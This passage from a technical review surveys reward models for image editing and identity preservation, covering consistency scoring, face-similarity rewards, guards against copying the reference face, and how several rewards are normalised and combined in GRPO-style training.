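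This is the opposite of Qwen's result, and it comes from better-matched data. However, the same VLM had a correlation of 0.19 before any training. Training on ratings shouldn't make a model worse at predicting them, so that run may have gone badly. Wu and colleagues also didn't train an editor on either version.

EditReward has no separate score for consistency, because the annotators' guidelines count unrequested changes under instruction-following. An instruction-following score of 3 can therefore mean that the editor missed a small detail or that it changed something it shouldn't have. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes gives high scores to edits with badly altered backgrounds. It gave about 3.5 out of 4 to one edit that changed the right object but severely distorted everything behind it. They also found that the model favours bright, saturated colours. It gave one vivid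 picture 3.8, while people gave it 2.0. The training images were only about 448 pixels across, which may have kept the model from detecting some small changes.

### EditScore: learning from GPT-4.1

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a general-purpose VLM, GPT-4.1, as the annotator. The researchers assembled about 70,000 examples for their reward model, with results from a varying selection of editing models. GPT-4.1 scored each result and gave its reasons. The researchers then removed all the results for an instruction if even the best scored badly, since the instruction was probably impossible for these models, or if all the scores were similar.

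EditScore, which comes in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, learned to write its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 25. It scores each edit twice. One score, called semantic consistency, covers both execution and the preservation of everything else. The other covers perceptual quality, such as realism and the absence of visible flaws. The reward is

√(semantic consistency × perceptual quality)

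An edit with scores of 16 and 25 gets 20 overall, and an edit with 0 on either gets 0. As with ICT × HP, high visual quality can't make up for a failed edit, but one of the two scores still combines execution and consistency.

Having the 7-billion-parameter model write its reasoning before scoring raised its accuracy on overall quality from 62.1% to 65.9%. Averaging its scores over four runs raised accuracy further, to 72.7%, above the 70.3% from a single run of the 72-billion-parameter version.

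Luo and colleagues also compared two annotators by training EditScore on the same examples scored by GPT-4.1 and by GPT-5. The two reward models were about equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the editor trained with the GPT-4.1 version scored slightly higher when either GPT model was the judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, for example, it scored 6.38 out of 10, against 6.29 for the other editor. They attribute this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores. As with Pref-GRPO's win rates, a wider spread can help only if the gap between good and bad edits grows relative to the random error. The difference of less than 0.1 could also be due to chance.

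### Two tests with the same name

Both teams released a test set called EditReward-Bench, and results on one say little about results on the other.

| | EditScore's test | EditReward's test |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,072 pairs | 500 groups of edits |
| Human judgements | Execution, consistency, overall quality | Instruction-following, visual quality |
| What counts as correct | The better edit scores higher | Every pair in a set of two, three or four edits is in the right order |
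| Best overall result in its paper | 76.3% (EditScore-72B, four runs) | 38.4% (EditReward) |

The 38.4% score is better than it looks, because a single mistake makes a whole set count as wrong and random guessing scores 13.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 score about the same, at 38.0% and 37.8%.

EditScore's test is more useful here because it scores consistency separately. GPT-5 was right on 77.7% of the execution pairs but only 66.9% of the consistency pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 70.3% and 56.0%. Luo and colleagues explain that judging consistency requires comparing two pictures in detail, whereas a model can often check execution by looking for the requested object or colour in the result. EditScore-72B, averaged over four runs, was almost equally accurate on both, at 75.5% and 73.5%.

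### FIRM-Edit: describe the differences, then score

In the work that produced FIRM-Gen, Zhao and colleagues noticed that VLMs are better at describing how two pictures differ than at grading an edit. For example, a VLM may miss a changed shop sign when scoring an edit but include it when prompted to list every difference.

The method for producing training scores therefore starts with a large VLM, which compares the source with the result and writes a report of both obvious and minor changes. A VLM then receives this report, the two pictures and the instruction, and gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for execution and consistency. For Result C, the report would list the red coat, the new lettering and the new shoes, so the scoring VLM would only have to identify which of these the user requested.

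Public collections of edits contain few bad ones, so Zhao and colleagues rewrote some of the instructions to create mismatches. For example, changing "make the coat red" to "make the coat green" turns a successful edit into a failed one. The method produced about 370,000 examples, which they used to train Qwen3-VL-8B into a reward model called FIRM-Edit-8B.

Human experts scored 301 other edits for execution and 256 for consistency. The table gives each model's mean absolute error, so lower is better.

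| Model | Execution | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.66 | 1.12 |

Zhao and colleagues aimed for an even spread of human scores. If the spread were perfectly even, a model that always gave a 3 would have an error of 1.2. The untrained 8B model's error was 1.12, so it was barely measuring consistency. Training reduced this error by 0.39, three times as much as it reduced the error for execution, but Gemini 3 Pro remained clearly better at consistency.

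The comparison shows that the whole method works, but it doesn't separate the effect of describing the differences first from the effect of training on 370,000 examples. Some further evidence suggests that general-purpose models miss small changes. When Zhao and colleagues trained image-editing models, Qwen3-VL models without fine-tuning consistently gave higher rewards than FIRM-Edit did.

### Testing on edits from the same editor

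*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (May 2026) introduces EditReward-Compass, a test with 2,251 pairs of edits covering 36 kinds of task. It is closer to training conditions than older tests, which mostly pair edits from different editors. For most tasks, the researchers sampled results from six editors using random noise, as in Flow-GRPO, so a pair could consist of two attempts by the same editor. For tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, where open editors often fail, they used ten models.

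Three annotators selected the candidate pairs, and five others checked them. A pair stayed in the test only if all five agreed on which edit was better. The labels should therefore be reliable, though the test may leave out pairs whose edits are closest in quality, which are common in training. For selected models, the table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | Instruction | Consistency | Visual quality | Overall |
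|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| EditReward, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.55 | – | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| EditScore, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

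The best general-purpose models beat both specialised models overall. Specialised training still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's consistency score from 0.25 to 0.52, and EditReward has the highest visual quality score of any model. The top general-purpose models are newer, and most are larger. However, Qwen3.5-9B, which is about the same size as EditScore, does much better than it on instructions and only slightly worse on consistency.

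The wording of the scoring prompt also matters. Without any training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 13 points higher overall on part of the test when given the benchmark's own prompt instead of EditScore's.

### What a score below one half means

When a judge scores 0.22 at picking the better of two edits, where guessing would score 0.5, the cause is more likely to be ties than a preference for the worse edit. If ties count as errors, a judge that often gives both edits the same rating, such as 4, can score far below 0.5 without ever preferring the worse edit.

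EditScore's test counts equal scores as errors, since the better edit has to score strictly higher. Luo and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, at 43.5%, is worse than chance at judging consistency. But if it gave equal scores to 30% of the pairs, it would be right on 62% of the others. The main text of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* doesn't state how the benchmark treats equal scores, but the very low figures suggest that it counts them as errors too.

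*R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a related task, in which the editor also receives a reference picture. On pairs where people saw a difference in how well the edits preserved the source, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the better edit only 11.3% of the time. It almost certainly gave both edits the same score in most of these pairs. Its accuracy rose to 35.4% when the test also included pairs that people had rated equal.

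Ties are still a weakness in a reward model, but they need a different remedy from wrong preferences. A finer scale helps. When Luo and colleagues changed the scoring range from 0–10 to 0–25, the accuracy of EditScore-7B rose from 60.5% to 65.9%. Averaging four runs also produces fractional scores, so some of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties rather than from better judgement. Qwen's probability-weighted average can also break ties, without the extra runs.

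### PreserveReward: two teachers with a closer view

The most recent of these models, from November 2026, scores only consistency. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PreserveReward* that a reward model has to notice small changes and also understand the whole scene. A close-up may show that a dog's markings have changed but can't show that one of three dogs has disappeared.

PreserveReward receives the two full pictures and the instruction, writes its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 25. The training set has 12,231 examples, of which 10,000 come from EditScore's data, originally scored by GPT-4.1. If the correct score is y and the model gives each possible score s a probability p(s), the loss is

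sum over s of p(s)·((s − y)/25)²

This loss differs from Qwen's, which squares the error of the average score. Suppose the correct score is 15 and the model splits its probability equally between 10 and 20. The average is 15, so Qwen's loss is zero. Here the loss is 0.04, and the model learns to concentrate its probability on 15.

This loss teaches the model what score to give but not which parts of the images to examine. Li and colleagues therefore add teachers that are copies of the model given extra evidence, as in CheckDistill, but they use two and update them slowly during training. The local teacher receives matching close-ups from the source and the result, and the joint teacher receives the close-ups and both full images. Another VLM chooses which regions to enlarge.

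The student writes its reasoning from the full pictures alone. At each word, the teachers compute the probability of each possible next word, given what they are shown, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. If the student is about to write that the dog is unchanged, a teacher with a close-up of its markings would give that a lower probability. The student learns to find details in the full picture that it would otherwise miss, and it doesn't need the close-ups after training.

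Two safeguards limit bad teaching. The first corrects the teachers' scores. If a teacher's expected error, measured as in the loss above, is more than 0.01, its probabilities q(s) become

q*(s) ∝ q(s)·exp(−λ·((s − y)/25)²)

with λ just large enough to bring the error down to 0.01. This is the smallest change to the teacher's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that meets the limit. For example, if the correct score is 20 and a teacher gives 10 and 20 a probability of 0.5 each, its expected error is 0.08. After the correction, the probabilities are about 0.06 and 0.94.

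The other safeguard is to choose a teacher for each batch. Li and colleagues compute the weight changes that the scoring loss would produce and those that each teacher would produce. They use the teacher whose changes would reduce the scoring loss most, or neither teacher if both would increase it.

They tested each part on the consistency pairs in EditScore's version of EditReward-Bench:

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy |
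|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Scoring loss only | 67.3% |
| Scoring loss and local teacher | 72.4% |
| Scoring loss and joint teacher | 73.5% |
| Both teachers, without choosing between them | 75.9% |
| Full method | 80.6% |

The scoring loss accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Some of that probably comes from removing ties, because the test counts equal scores as errors unless people also rated the edits equal. The teachers and safeguards add another 13.3 points, a large gain for a model that receives no extra information at inference.

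The 27-billion-parameter version reached 84.7% on that test and 84.6% on EditReward-Compass, where the same VLM scored 58.0% before training. On EditReward-Compass, GPT-6 Sol reached 81.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol 79.7%, and the largest version of EditScore 58.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 617 pairs, so the lead over GPT-6 Sol comes to 19 pairs. PreserveReward is therefore competitive with the best general-purpose models, but this lead is too small to show that it is better. Its practical advantage is that a developer can run it locally on every rollout.

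The 84.6% covers only the consistency pairs, so it can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score of 0.74 in the benchmark's paper. Consistency scores for the same model also differ between that paper and Li and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.60 in the first and 73.6% in the second, while Qwen3.5-9B scores at least 0.45 and 39.2%. Different prompts and ways of handling scores could explain this.

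### R²LR: repairing automatic scores

PreserveReward corrects its teachers using the scores in its training data, which helps only if those scores are right. Huang and colleagues work on the scores themselves. In their task, an instruction might be to replace a burger with the one in a reference picture. A good edit has to match the reference, follow the instruction, preserve the rest of the source and look good, and each aspect gets a score from 0 to 5. They generated 300,000 edits and had a VLM score them, with human scores for 20,000 examples as an anchor.

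They assume that a VLM's score can be wrong in two ways. It may be informative but biased, as when a strict judge gives a 3 to everything that people would give a 4, or it may be a guess. For a human score y and a VLM score m, the model is

P(m given y) = ρ·T(y, m) + (1 − ρ)·G(m)

Here ρ is the probability that the score is informative, T describes the VLM's bias, and G describes its guesses, which don't depend on y. A small model predicts ρ from the VLM's uncertainty about its score and the instruction text. T also varies with the instruction, since a VLM may score object replacements strictly and style changes leniently. Huang and colleagues fit all of these by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating which scores were guesses and updating the model to match those estimates.

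For each aspect, they then take the 5% of scores most likely to be guesses and have the VLM redo them, this time with two similar human-scored examples in the prompt. If a new score still looks unreliable, they discard the edit. This keeps some of the difficult cases that a simple filter would remove. But adding examples doesn't always help. In the paper's tests, adding two lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

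Finally, they correct the remaining scores for bias. Suppose people give scores of 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and the VLM gives a 3 to 60% of the edits that people score 3, 50% of those they score 4 and 10% of those they score 5. When the VLM gives a 3, the probabilities that the human score is 3, 4 or 5 are then 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The average is 3.6, which rounds to a corrected score of 4.

The reward model learns from the repaired scores using EditReward's approach, with an extra loss term for ties. If two edits have the same repaired score for preservation, this term penalizes differences between their predicted scores, more heavily when both labels are reliable. This gives each aspect its own supervision, whereas EditReward learns mainly from which edit is better overall.

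Huang and colleagues report that their model agrees with human preferences better than GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. Their result isn't comparable with PreserveReward's 84.6% because their edits involve a third picture, people judged four aspects, and one of the two accuracy measures gives credit for recognising ties.

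## Scoring whether a face is still the same person

People notice changes in a face that they would miss in a coat or a shop sign. Xu and colleagues found, in the Qwen system, that a VLM could judge whether an edit kept a picture's overall structure but could not reliably detect subtle changes to a person's identity. So they added a separate scorer that compares face embeddings, the lists of numbers that a face-recognition network computes from photographs. They don't name the network or say how often the VLM missed a changed face.

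*PaCo-RL* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that untrained VLMs are weak at this kind of comparison. People ranked four pictures by how consistent each was with a reference picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rankings correlated at 0.14 with the human ones, compared with 0.21 for CLIP and for DreamSim, an older measure of visual similarity. The test covers style and logic as well as identity, so it doesn't isolate faces.

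### From a face to a number

A face scorer works in four steps:

1. A detector finds the face in the reference picture and in the new picture.
2. The program rotates and scales each face so that landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth fall in standard positions.
3. A face-recognition network turns each aligned face into an embedding.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

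The usual network is ArcFace (2019). It is trained on photographs labelled by person, with a loss that adds an angular margin to push the embeddings of different people further apart. *AIFR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that takes a 112 × 112 pixel image of a face and outputs 512 numbers.

For a reference embedding a and a new embedding b, the score is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

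where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the reference was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A result with embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) gets 0.6·0.8 + 0.8·0 + 0·0.6 = 0.48, since both lists have length 1. A result with embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96) gets 0.22, so it looks less like the person in the reference.

The maximum similarity between two face embeddings is 1, but a good generated picture shouldn't reach it. On a benchmark used in *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026), two real photographs of the same person have an average similarity of only 0.52, because expression, light and angle also affect the embedding. A generator that scores far above this has probably copied features of the reference photograph as well as the person in it.

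A high similarity score is also weak evidence of identity unless the network gives other individuals lower scores. *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK* (Kilrain, Carlyn et al., 2025) studied this with photographs of individual cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards. CLIP gave real photographs an average similarity of 0.93. But when it used one photograph to search for others of the same animal among lookalikes, its ranking scored only 0.49, where 1 means that every correct photograph came first. A network trained to recognise individual animals gave a lower average similarity of 0.65, but its ranking scored 0.80.

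Kilrain and colleagues therefore propose testing generators by searching such a gallery with each generated picture. They didn't test human faces, but the result helps explain why developers use a face-recognition network instead of a general image encoder.

### ID-Aligner: likeness as a reward

*ID-Aligner* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used face similarity to train generators that put a given person into new scenes. The method follows ReFL but takes its reward from the face network. It finds the face in the predicted picture, compares it with the given person's face, and minimises 1 − similarity.

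Chen and colleagues noticed that demanding a strict likeness could produce rigid pictures, strange poses and distorted limbs, so they added a reward for appeal, learned from human choices, and one for body structure. To train the structure reward, they extracted poses from photographs, twisted them at random and generated people in the twisted poses as the bad example in each pair.

When they adapted a generator to one person from several photographs, they used the average of the photographs' embeddings as the reference. This makes the score depend less on the expression or lighting of any single photograph.

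### UMO: several people in one picture

With two or more people, the program also has to match generated faces to references. Generators often blend the faces, leave someone out, or combine one person's face with another's clothes. *UMO*, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), addresses this by comparing every reference with every face in the picture.

Suppose the references are Ana and Ben, and the similarities are:

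| | Face 1 | Face 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total. Here it matches Ana with face 1 and Ben with face 2, for a total of 1.1 instead of 0.5. For M references and N detected faces, the reward is

(sum of the matched similarities − sum of all the others) / (M·N)

which gives (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2)/4 = 0.15. If both faces were the same blend of Ana and Ben, with a similarity of 0.4 everywhere, the reward would be 0. The subtraction penalises blending, but it would also push apart the faces of two sisters who really do look alike.

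Another weakness of the formula is that the reward rises to (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.20 if Ben disappears from the picture. This may do little harm in UMO, because UMO sends gradients through the faces it detects and keeps training on the ordinary pre-training loss. But a model trained with a method such as GRPO, which would use the formula only as a score, could learn to leave people out.

Cheng and colleagues trained two existing generators, UNO and OmniGen2. The table gives results for UNO on prompts with several subjects. Higher is better in both columns. The second column measures how clearly the best match for each reference stands out from the next best.

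| Training of UNO | Face similarity | Separation of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary training on the same data | 33.9 | 62.9 |
| Similarity reward without matching | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Full UMO reward | 69.1 | 78.1 |

The plain similarity reward accounts for most of the gain in likeness, and the matching for most of the gain in separation. Ordinary training helped little, probably because a face covers a small part of the picture and contributes little to the pre-training loss. Experts and non-experts also ranked UMO first for identity, prompt-following and image quality. The method still works less well as the number of people grows, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the underlying generators handling many references poorly.

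### Trained judges and current systems

*PaCo-RL* instead trains the VLM itself. Its reward model outputs the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether two pictures are consistent. Ping and colleagues trained it on about 55,000 labelled pairs, mostly derived from human rankings. This raised its correlation with human judgments from 0.14 to 0.29.

They then used it to train FLUX.1-dev to make sets of matching pictures, such as the same dentist in several scenes. They scored the results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and, because the reward model was built from that VLM, also with Gemma-3-4B, which is from another family. The best earlier open system scored 0.36 for identity with Qwen and 0.72 with Gemma, and the newly trained model scored 0.51 and 0.84. Most of the characters are invented, so the score measures whether pictures of the same character match each other, not whether a picture still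 looks like a real person whom friends would recognise.

Current general-purpose systems combine the two approaches. Swift-Image (Hu et al.) uses a VLM to judge how well an edit matches its reference pictures, and adds ArcFace as a reward for identity. The Qwen system divides these tasks in the same way. Both train on the scores alone, without sending gradients through the face network. The main results in both reports are for all the rewards combined, so they don't show how much the face scorer contributes.

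### Checking with a second recogniser

If the same face recogniser provides both the reward and the final measurement, a rise in similarity is hard to interpret. The generator may preserve the person better, or it may have learned small patterns that raise the recogniser's score without making the face look more alike. As with other rewards, the risk of learning such patterns may be greater when gradients pass through the network. A second recogniser with different weights, used for the final measurement, is less likely to respond to the same patterns.

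*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to video. Its method, IPRO, trains models that animate a still picture. Faces in such videos tend to look less like the original person over time, especially when they are small and the person moves a lot. IPRO uses ArcFace as the reward and sends the gradient back through the last four denoising steps.

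| Network measuring similarity to the input picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, also used as the reward | 0.578 | 0.694 |
| A second face-recognition network | 0.581 | 0.699 |

The gain is just as large under the second network, so IPRO probably didn't exploit a quirk of ArcFace. Shen and colleagues also showed 96 volunteers videos made from 50 pictures. The volunteers preferred IPRO's videos for preserving identity and rated them about the same as the original model's on movement, visual quality and match with the prompt.

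The check can't catch every form of reward hacking, because two recognisers may share a weakness. In particular, both will give a high score to a stiff copy of the input face.

The Qwen report gives no face-similarity scores. Cheng and colleagues evaluate UMO with the face network from an existing benchmark but don't say whether that network differs from the one they used as the reward.

### Copying the photograph instead of the person

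The easiest way to get a high similarity score is to reproduce the reference face exactly, with the same expression, angle and lighting. A user who asks for a laughing portrait then gets the unsmiling face from the original photograph on a new body.

IPRO discourages this in two ways. It compares each generated frame with every face in a real video of the person and averages the scores. Suppose the real video has five frames. A copy of the first might score 1.0 against that frame and 0.5 against the other four, for an average of 0.6. A new expression that scores 0.6 against all five gets the same reward, so copying earns no extra reward. IPRO also applies the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

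Shen and colleagues removed each defence in turn. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the faces in each video were unnaturally rigid.

| Training | Face similarity | Rigid videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 7% |
| Full IPRO | 0.694 | 10% |
| Without the pool of faces | 0.739 | 52% |
| Without the drift penalty | 0.754 | 58% |

A developer who looked only at similarity would therefore choose one of the worst versions. The rigidity figures depend on a single VLM's yes-or-no answers, but the differences are very large.

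A model can also learn to copy faces before any reward is used. AnyPhoto, which places several people at chosen positions, learns by reconstructing photographs. If the reference faces come from the photograph being reconstructed, the easiest solution is to paste them in. When Yuan asked a model trained this way for a line drawing, the face still looked pasted from the photograph.

Yuan's remedy is to replace up to half of the reference faces with other photographs of the same people, and to blur or recolour the versions that mark each face's position. A loss based on ArcFace similarity trains the model to learn what the different photographs of a person have in common. This is supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but the loss uses the same similarity measure as the rewards above. The next table gives results for pictures of three or four people. The target is another real photograph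 of the same people, and the copying score runs from about −1 for the target itself to about 1 for the reference.

| Version of AnyPhoto | Similarity to target | Similarity to reference | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.494 | 0.836 | 0.518 |
| With replaced and altered references | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.071 |
| With the ArcFace loss as well | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.186 |

Changing the references stopped most of the copying but also removed the likeness, and the ArcFace loss restored much of that likeness. The final version is a little less similar to the target, and far less similar to the reference, than the version that copied.

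In Yuan's tests on pictures of one person, UMO's similarity to the reference photograph was 0.732, compared with 0.600 for AnyPhoto and 0.521 between two real photographs. But UMO and AnyPhoto were almost equally similar to the target photograph, at 0.458 and 0.448. Most of UMO's extra similarity therefore reflects the particular reference photograph, although UMO's base generator may be partly responsible.

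In Swift-Image, Hu and colleagues reduce copying by giving successive input pictures widely spaced position codes. Without that spacing, the network treats patches at the same coordinates in different pictures as close neighbours.

The gallery test by Kilrain and colleagues would not catch this failure, because an exact copy of the reference would match the right person as easily as a real photograph does.

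### Hidden, turned and ageing faces

A face scorer has nothing to compare when the detector finds no face. One sample edit in the Qwen report is a request for a character sheet with front, side and back views, and the back view shouldn't show a face. Xu and colleagues don't say how their scorer handles this case.

Under GRPO, giving a score of 0 to a picture with no detectable face shrinks the differences in advantage between the other pictures. If four rollouts score 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0, their advantages are +0.65, +0.58, +0.50 and −1.73, so the update mostly teaches the generator to keep a face visible and barely distinguishes the other three rollouts. Without the fourth rollout, those three would get +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Leaving pictures with no detectable face unscored avoids this, but the generator might then learn to hide a face it can't reproduce.

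Shen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by filtering their training data. They discard videos in which fewer than 40% of frames have a detectable face, and use a VLM to remove those in which a phone or mask covers the face. The drawback is that the generator trains on few examples of hidden faces.

A turned head causes a milder version of the problem. A correct profile may score as less similar to a frontal reference than another frontal view would, so the reward favours images that ignore an instruction to turn. IPRO's pool of faces helps because it covers several angles. Developers can build such pools for training even though users usually supply only one photograph. Cheng and colleagues, for example, collected pictures of each person for UMO from different clips of the same long video.

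Changes of age are harder to score. Making a man look seventy requires changes to his skin, hair and face shape, but a scorer that compares the result with the young face gives more reward for changing less. A pool taken from one video doesn't help, since the person is the same age throughout. The main experiments on UMO, IPRO and AIFR don't test ageing.

### Make-up and drawing styles

Dai and colleagues measured how well ArcFace recognises people after an image generator has added make-up or redrawn them as anime characters. They set the threshold so that ArcFace accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of different people as matches, and counted how many pairs of the same person it accepted.

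The proposed fix, AIFR, adds a small module halfway through ArcFace, which is otherwise unchanged. The module estimates how much make-up or drawing has shifted ArcFace's features, then corrects them separately for each region of the face. It is trained on pairs of altered and ordinary pictures, but after training it needs only the altered one. The figures are the percentage of same-person pairs accepted as a match.

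| Altered portraits | ArcFace | ArcFace, fully retrained | AIFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up, same generator as in training | 56.8 | 47.3 | 88.1 |
| Make-up, new generator | 40.9 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Anime, same generator as in training | 75.5 | 77.9 | 92.5 |
| Anime, new generators | 52.3 | 32.3 | 60.2 |

The correction works well on the generators it has learned from but much less well on others, which is a concern because reward training changes a generator's style. Some of ArcFace's rejections may also be correct, since the generators could have altered the person's features along with the make-up.

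Dai and colleagues designed AIFR for recognising people and didn't test it as a reward. In a GRPO group, a drop in similarity that affects every rollout equally would cancel out. The drop becomes a problem when rollouts differ in how far they carry out the edit. If one adds heavy make-up as requested and another adds almost none, an uncorrected face scorer will tend to score the second higher. The combined reward determines how much weight the face score gets against instruction-following.

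### Unequal accuracy across groups

Face-recognition networks can be less accurate for groups that are rare in their training photographs. The Qwen report and the papers on UMO and IPRO don't break down their results by skin tone, sex or age, so they don't show whether their rewards preserve likeness equally well for everyone.

The effect on training would depend on the kind of error. If a network overestimates similarity by 0.1 for all faces from one group of people, GRPO removes the error, because all the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same person. If the network separates those people's faces poorly, a changed face may score as well as a faithful one. GRPO would then train mostly on random differences, and the generator would learn less about preserving their faces. A second recogniser would reveal this problem only if its training data didn't have the same gap.

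### Misuse

A generator that preserves identity better can also make more convincing pictures of people who never agreed to appear in them. Shen and colleagues describe uses for IPRO in creative work, accessibility and research, but acknowledge that it may increase the risk of non-consensual deepfakes and misinformation. They promise to work with legal and ethics experts and affected communities but describe no specific safeguard.

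The underlying model had a similarity of 0.578 before training, which indicates that the reward strengthens an ability it already had. The same kind of network can also help find fakes. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's use of face recognition to compare faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures. Such a system should more easily match a fake that closely preserves a celebrity's face, but this helps only people whose photographs are in its database.

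## Combining several rewards into one training signal

A face scorer gives its highest mark to an edit that leaves the photograph untouched, so it is useful only alongside a reward for carrying out the instruction. Most of the other rewards are just as incomplete, while GRPO and DiffusionNFT need a single number for each picture. The obvious way to get one is a weighted sum:

R = w_1·R_1 + w_2·R_2 + … + w_K·R_K

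Here R_1 to R_K are the scores from the K reward models, and the weights w_1 to w_K express how much each should matter.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The weights mean little if the scores have different scales. Suppose an image-editing model makes four versions of a portrait. A VLM scores each version from 1 to 5 on how well it follows the instruction, and a face scorer measures how similar the face is to the original.

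| Edit | Instruction | Face | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.70 | −0.67 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.40 | −1.25 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 0.70 | +1.25 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 0.40 | +0.67 | 0 |

In the plain sum, one point on the instruction scale outweighs a large change to the face, so D gets a clearly positive advantage and A gets a clearly negative one. A common remedy is to rescale every reward to between 0 and 1 and take the average, as *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) does with two quality scores, a text-recognition score and an object detector. The rewards can still differ in influence, because one whose scores all fall between 0.26 and 0.30 changes the average far less than a check that gives either 0 or 1.

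In the Qwen system, Xu and colleagues normalise each reward within its prompt group first and apply the weights afterwards:

A(x_i) = w_1·(R_1(x_i) − μ_1)/σ_1 + … + w_K·(R_K(x_i) − μ_K)/σ_K

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the pictures made from one prompt, and the weights add up to 1. The last column of the table uses this formula with equal weights. A and D each do well on one reward and badly on the other, so both get 0.

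The formula adapts Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, a method for language models. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum of rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers, and two checks each score an answer 0 or 1. GRPO assigns the answers advantages of −1 and +1 if the second passes one more check than the first, and also if the second passes both checks and the first passes neither. Normalising each check separately and adding the results gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second.

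GDPO then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch, so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Qwen's formula has no such step. Its weights add up to 1, so the advantages can't grow, but they shrink when the rewards disagree.

Averaged over five runs, a small language model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy at calling external programs, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. All the experiments in the GDPO paper use language models, so they are only indirect evidence for image models. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies GDPO slightly closer to image generation, using it to train small language models that rewrite prompts for image generators.

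### When noise counts as much as a real difference

Dividing by the standard deviation can make noise in one reward count as much as a real difference in another. The Qwen report doesn't discuss this problem, but it follows directly from the formula. Suppose four edits have instruction scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 and face similarities of 0.71, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.72. The 0.01 gap in similarity is probably noise, yet normalisation turns the face scores into −1, +1, −1 and +1, as large as the −1, −1, +1 and +1 from the instruction scores. With equal weights, the four edits average −1, 0, 0 and +1. The second and third edits therefore get the same reward, even though the second largely failed and the third largely succeeded.

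This is the same "illusory advantage" that Wang and colleagues describe, but it is harder to notice with several rewards, because large differences in one can hide tiny differences in another.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true one, and recommends discarding prompts whose scores vary little, using more discriminating reward models, or adjusting the division by the standard deviation. Its own adjustment drops the division and only subtracts the mean, which can backfire with several rewards. When Liu and colleagues dropped the division from GRPO in the test with external programs, 0% of the model's answers were in the required format.

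*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* takes a middle course, normalising each reward over the whole batch (24 pictures for each of 48 prompts) and subtracting each prompt's own mean only after adding the rewards together. If face similarity had a standard deviation of 0.10 across such a batch, the gap of 0.01 in the example would become 0.1, compared with 2 under Qwen's formula. However, prompts whose pictures vary widely influence training more than the others.

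### Choosing prompts and weights

Xu and colleagues remove some uninformative prompts before training begins. The original generator makes a group of pictures for each candidate prompt, and the reward models score them. The prompt stays only if the gap between the highest and lowest combined scores exceeds a threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove a prompt with scores of 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.3, a gap of 0.2, but keep one with scores of 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, a gap of 2.0. They write that this makes training significantly more efficient, but they don't report the threshold or a measurement of the benefit.

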